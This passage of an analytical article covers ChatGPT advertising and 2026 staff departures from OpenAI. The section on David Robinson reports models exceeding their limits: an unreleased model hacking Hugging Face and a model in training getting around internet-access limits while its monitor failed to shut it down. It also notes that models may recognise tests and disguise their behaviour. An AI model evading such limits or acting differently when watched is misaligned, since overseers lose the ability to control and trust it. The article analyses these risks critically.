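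Targeting has also become more elaborate. In October OpenAI described a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of a conversation and runs the ad auctions (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). New integrations make it easier for advertisers to send OpenAI their conversion data (records of purchases and other actions that follow an ad), according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Because this data goes from advertisers to OpenAI, sharing it does not breach the promise to keep conversations private, but it does help OpenAI learn which ads get people to buy.

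Sponsored Agents is the new format closest to what Hitzig feared. OpenAI began testing it in September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click on an ad can start a conversation with a business-sponsored AI agent. ChatGPT's own answers stay separate, so the principle of answer independence still holds. But a person who came to ChatGPT for neutral advice can, with one click, end up talking to an agent acting on the seller's behalf.

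### Outside evidence on answers and audiences

So far, outside research is consistent with OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. Search Engine Land reports that in an SE Ranking study, only 3.63% of advertisers also appeared among the sources of the answer above their ad, and answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time. These low figures make crude favouritism unlikely, but ruling out a subtle effect would require comparing the answers with those given to the same questions on an ad-free plan.

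OpenAI says that it does not mix ads into answers, but users would probably not notice if it did. In the experiments of *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people showed no significant preference between ordinary chatbot answers and answers with embedded ads. They also did not necessarily think worse of a chatbot that served ads, especially when it did not disclose them. OpenAI's promise matters because the technique is easy to use. *Just Ask for a Table* cites an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a mild instruction from the operator.

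*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, is the largest independent study of the ads themselves. For the study, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa used neighbourhood data to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa discussed the findings in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

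Their main finding was that accounts with lower incomes saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. Over a $50,000 difference, that compounds to about 0.36, so the richer account's odds would be roughly a third of the poorer one's, though this estimate is loose because the 0.98 is rounded. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

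The study does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people, because advertisers' choices or differences in what the simulated accounts discussed could also explain the pattern. None of the five principles requires equal exposure to ads, so the pattern does not breach them. It does complicate the argument about access, because among people on the ad-supported tiers, those with the least money may be seeing the most ads.

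## Who else objected to where OpenAI was taking its research and products?

Jerry Tworek and David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 and explained why under their own names. Tworek, a vice president of research, thought the company had become too conservative to pursue risky ideas. Robinson, who oversaw its safety reports, thought it was moving from launch to launch too quickly to be careful.

### Jerry Tworek and high-risk research

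Tworek helped build GPT-4, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first coding models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He then ran the team behind o1 and o3, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In his January interview with Core Memory, he said that risky, pioneering work had become hard to do at OpenAI. He thought the large AI companies had grown conservative and that there might be better ideas elsewhere.

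Tworek has given several causes, according to The Decoder. Companies compete so fiercely to have the best model that they need constant progress to keep their users and justify their spending on chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so projects that cut across them are hard to start. Pay is also "pretty crazy these days", which makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on an idea that might fail.

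Tworek described no scandal, and most of the pressures he described affect every leading AI company, so they are weak evidence of a problem specific to OpenAI.

Unnamed sources gave a more contentious account to the Financial Times, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to Tworek said he wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model learns from new data over time without losing what it already knows. This is hard because training a language model on new material can erase some of its older skills. Leadership reportedly rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and he ended up in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The newspaper's sources said Pachocki doubted the method Tworek favoured and saw more promise in the language-model architecture OpenAI already used.

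If that account is right, the two men disagreed at least partly about science. A chief scientist with limited computing power has to turn down some projects, and may reject one because it seems unlikely to work, regardless of whether it would help ChatGPT. But commercial pressure can also affect which ideas look promising, and outsiders can't tell how much it mattered here.

### Was ChatGPT crowding out long-term research?

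The Financial Times based its wider claim that ChatGPT was drawing resources away from long-term research partly on how OpenAI allocates computing power. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E reportedly felt neglected. A former senior employee said that people outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

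Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that hundreds of projects started by researchers were exploring questions beyond any single product. He also said that releasing products improves the science by providing faster feedback.

Chen and the employees could both be right. If OpenAI spent 60% of its computing power on long-term research, for example, with 55 percentage points going to language models, long-term research would get a majority, but all other approaches would share only 5% of the total. Chen gave no breakdown by approach, so his reply counts against the claim that OpenAI had abandoned long-term research but does not rule out the narrower complaint that the company had committed nearly everything to one approach.

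That bet may have been sensible. Altman had declared the December emergency after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. One former employee told the Financial Times that the race "often requires focus", which means doing what a company knows best and expecting it to work.

The newspaper listed Tworek, Andrea Vallone and Cunningham among those who left over the shift in strategy, but reported different reasons for their departures. Cunningham reportedly complained about advocacy. Two people familiar with Vallone's exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

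Vallone's case is closer to Hitzig's worry about engagement than to Tworek's about computing power, because a company that wants people to return every day has a reason to tolerate some attachment. But Vallone did not respond to the newspaper, and it is unclear whether her job was impossible because OpenAI refused to change the product or because nobody knew how to solve the problem.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

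Robinson's essay in The Atlantic is titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". During three and a half years at the company, he led the safety team's transparency work and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models.

He is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. His team explained to outsiders what each model did and what risks it carried. He joined in 2023, sceptical of both AI hype and predictions of catastrophe, but later decided that he could not rule catastrophe out. His job gave him a close view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but less authority on technical questions.

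Robinson mainly objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and improving safeguards in response. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology column about his essay. A company that relies on finding problems after release will sometimes find serious ones. For example, if each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46% over 12 launches and 92% over 50.

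Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson also argues that the stakes of these failures grow as the technology becomes more capable. Fixing each problem should make failures rarer, but if better safeguards halved their number while each one did three times as much damage, the expected harm would still rise by half.

Iterative deployment also depends on being able to recover from mistakes. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, warned of a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If he is right, a company might not get a second try. Robinson cites this warning and concludes that "the time for trial and error is over". This is the strongest part of Robinson's case because it holds even if iterative deployment has worked well so far. It is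 a much weaker objection to ordinary product updates whose faults OpenAI can reverse.

Robinson blames the company's pace and culture more than its staff. He calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but writes that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

His examples come from the summer of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and nobody knew at the time. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but later reported that a model in training had got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to.

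The second failure is awkward for OpenAI because the company relies on learning from the first. But both happened before release, and postponing a launch would not by itself have kept a model in training off the internet. The incidents are therefore better evidence against trial and error in general than against the pace of product launches. Launch pressure may have left too little time to secure the test systems, but a documented case of OpenAI cutting a safety check short to meet a launch date would be more direct evidence against that pace.

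### The comparison with nuclear plants

Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants and busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" to stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

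He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control for financial systems, though the company may have employed some he didn't meet. This is one of his most concrete complaints, and OpenAI could address it by hiring such people.

Redundancy works well when safeguards fail independently. If three such safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together only once in a million. If one flaw can defeat all three, the risk could be as high as one in a hundred. A reactor does not try to get past its safeguards, but Robinson notes that models may already be able to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. A model that did so could pass several checks in the same way.

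Nuclear engineers also understand their reactors far better than AI researchers understand their models. Robinson seems to accept this, because he also calls for a new science of alignment (making AI systems follow human goals and values) before anyone builds much stronger models. Experts from other industries could improve OpenAI's planning and shutdown procedures right away, but they could not supply that science.

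Nuclear power and aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents. Unlike with AI, regulators can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, whatever its owner's competitors are doing. The essay emphasizes culture more than new laws, but Robinson later argued in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that government regulation is necessary, according to Talking Points Memo. A former employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI has "less of a luxury to slow down" because its rivals could pull ahead, a problem that regulation would help with.

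### OpenAI's reply to Robinson

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

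These measures are aimed at the kind of failures Robinson describes, but they do not address his complaint about culture, and a promise to slow down when necessary depends on who decides that it is necessary. In the week of Robinson's essay, however, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That is good evidence that OpenAI does not always put launches first, although such tests catch only the problems they are designed to detect.

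Altman had also backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. Altman and Robinson therefore seem to agree that the industry is moving too fast, but supporting a joint slowdown does not mean Altman thinks OpenAI has been careless.

Many readers distrusted Robinson's motives. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, complained about employees who speak up only after making their money, according to 爱范儿. Some suspected a stunt to promote OpenAI's stock-market listing. Elsewhere, one reader proposed that everyone who writes such a letter should disclose their shares in the company. Disclosure would help readers judge what Robinson says he saw inside OpenAI, but his argument about iterative deployment does not depend on his honesty. If he still owns shares, he also had a financial reason to stay quiet.

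### Chloé Bakalar's unexplained exit

Chloé Bakalar, formerly Meta's chief ethicist, joined OpenAI in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. The newspaper mentioned her departure alongside those of Johannes Heidecke and Josh Achiam, at a time of growing scrutiny of how OpenAI develops its models.

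Neither her job title nor the timing of her departure is evidence that she left in protest. She might have left quietly because she had a better offer, lost her role in a reorganisation or disagreed with a decision.

A cluster of exits is weaker evidence of objections to OpenAI's direction than it seems. A company with 5,000 employees and 10% annual turnover loses about 500 people a year, so a journalist looking for departures from safety and ethics jobs would probably find several. Tech Brew (2026), writing in the week Hitzig resigned, acknowledged that turnover at large technology companies is normal, but took the recent exits across the AI industry as a sign of "a bigger ethical problem". The same article covered Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who had just left Elon Musk's xAI with friendly public farewells. Without a statement from Bakalar or a well-sourced account of her reasons, her exit should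 count as staff turnover, not as an objection.
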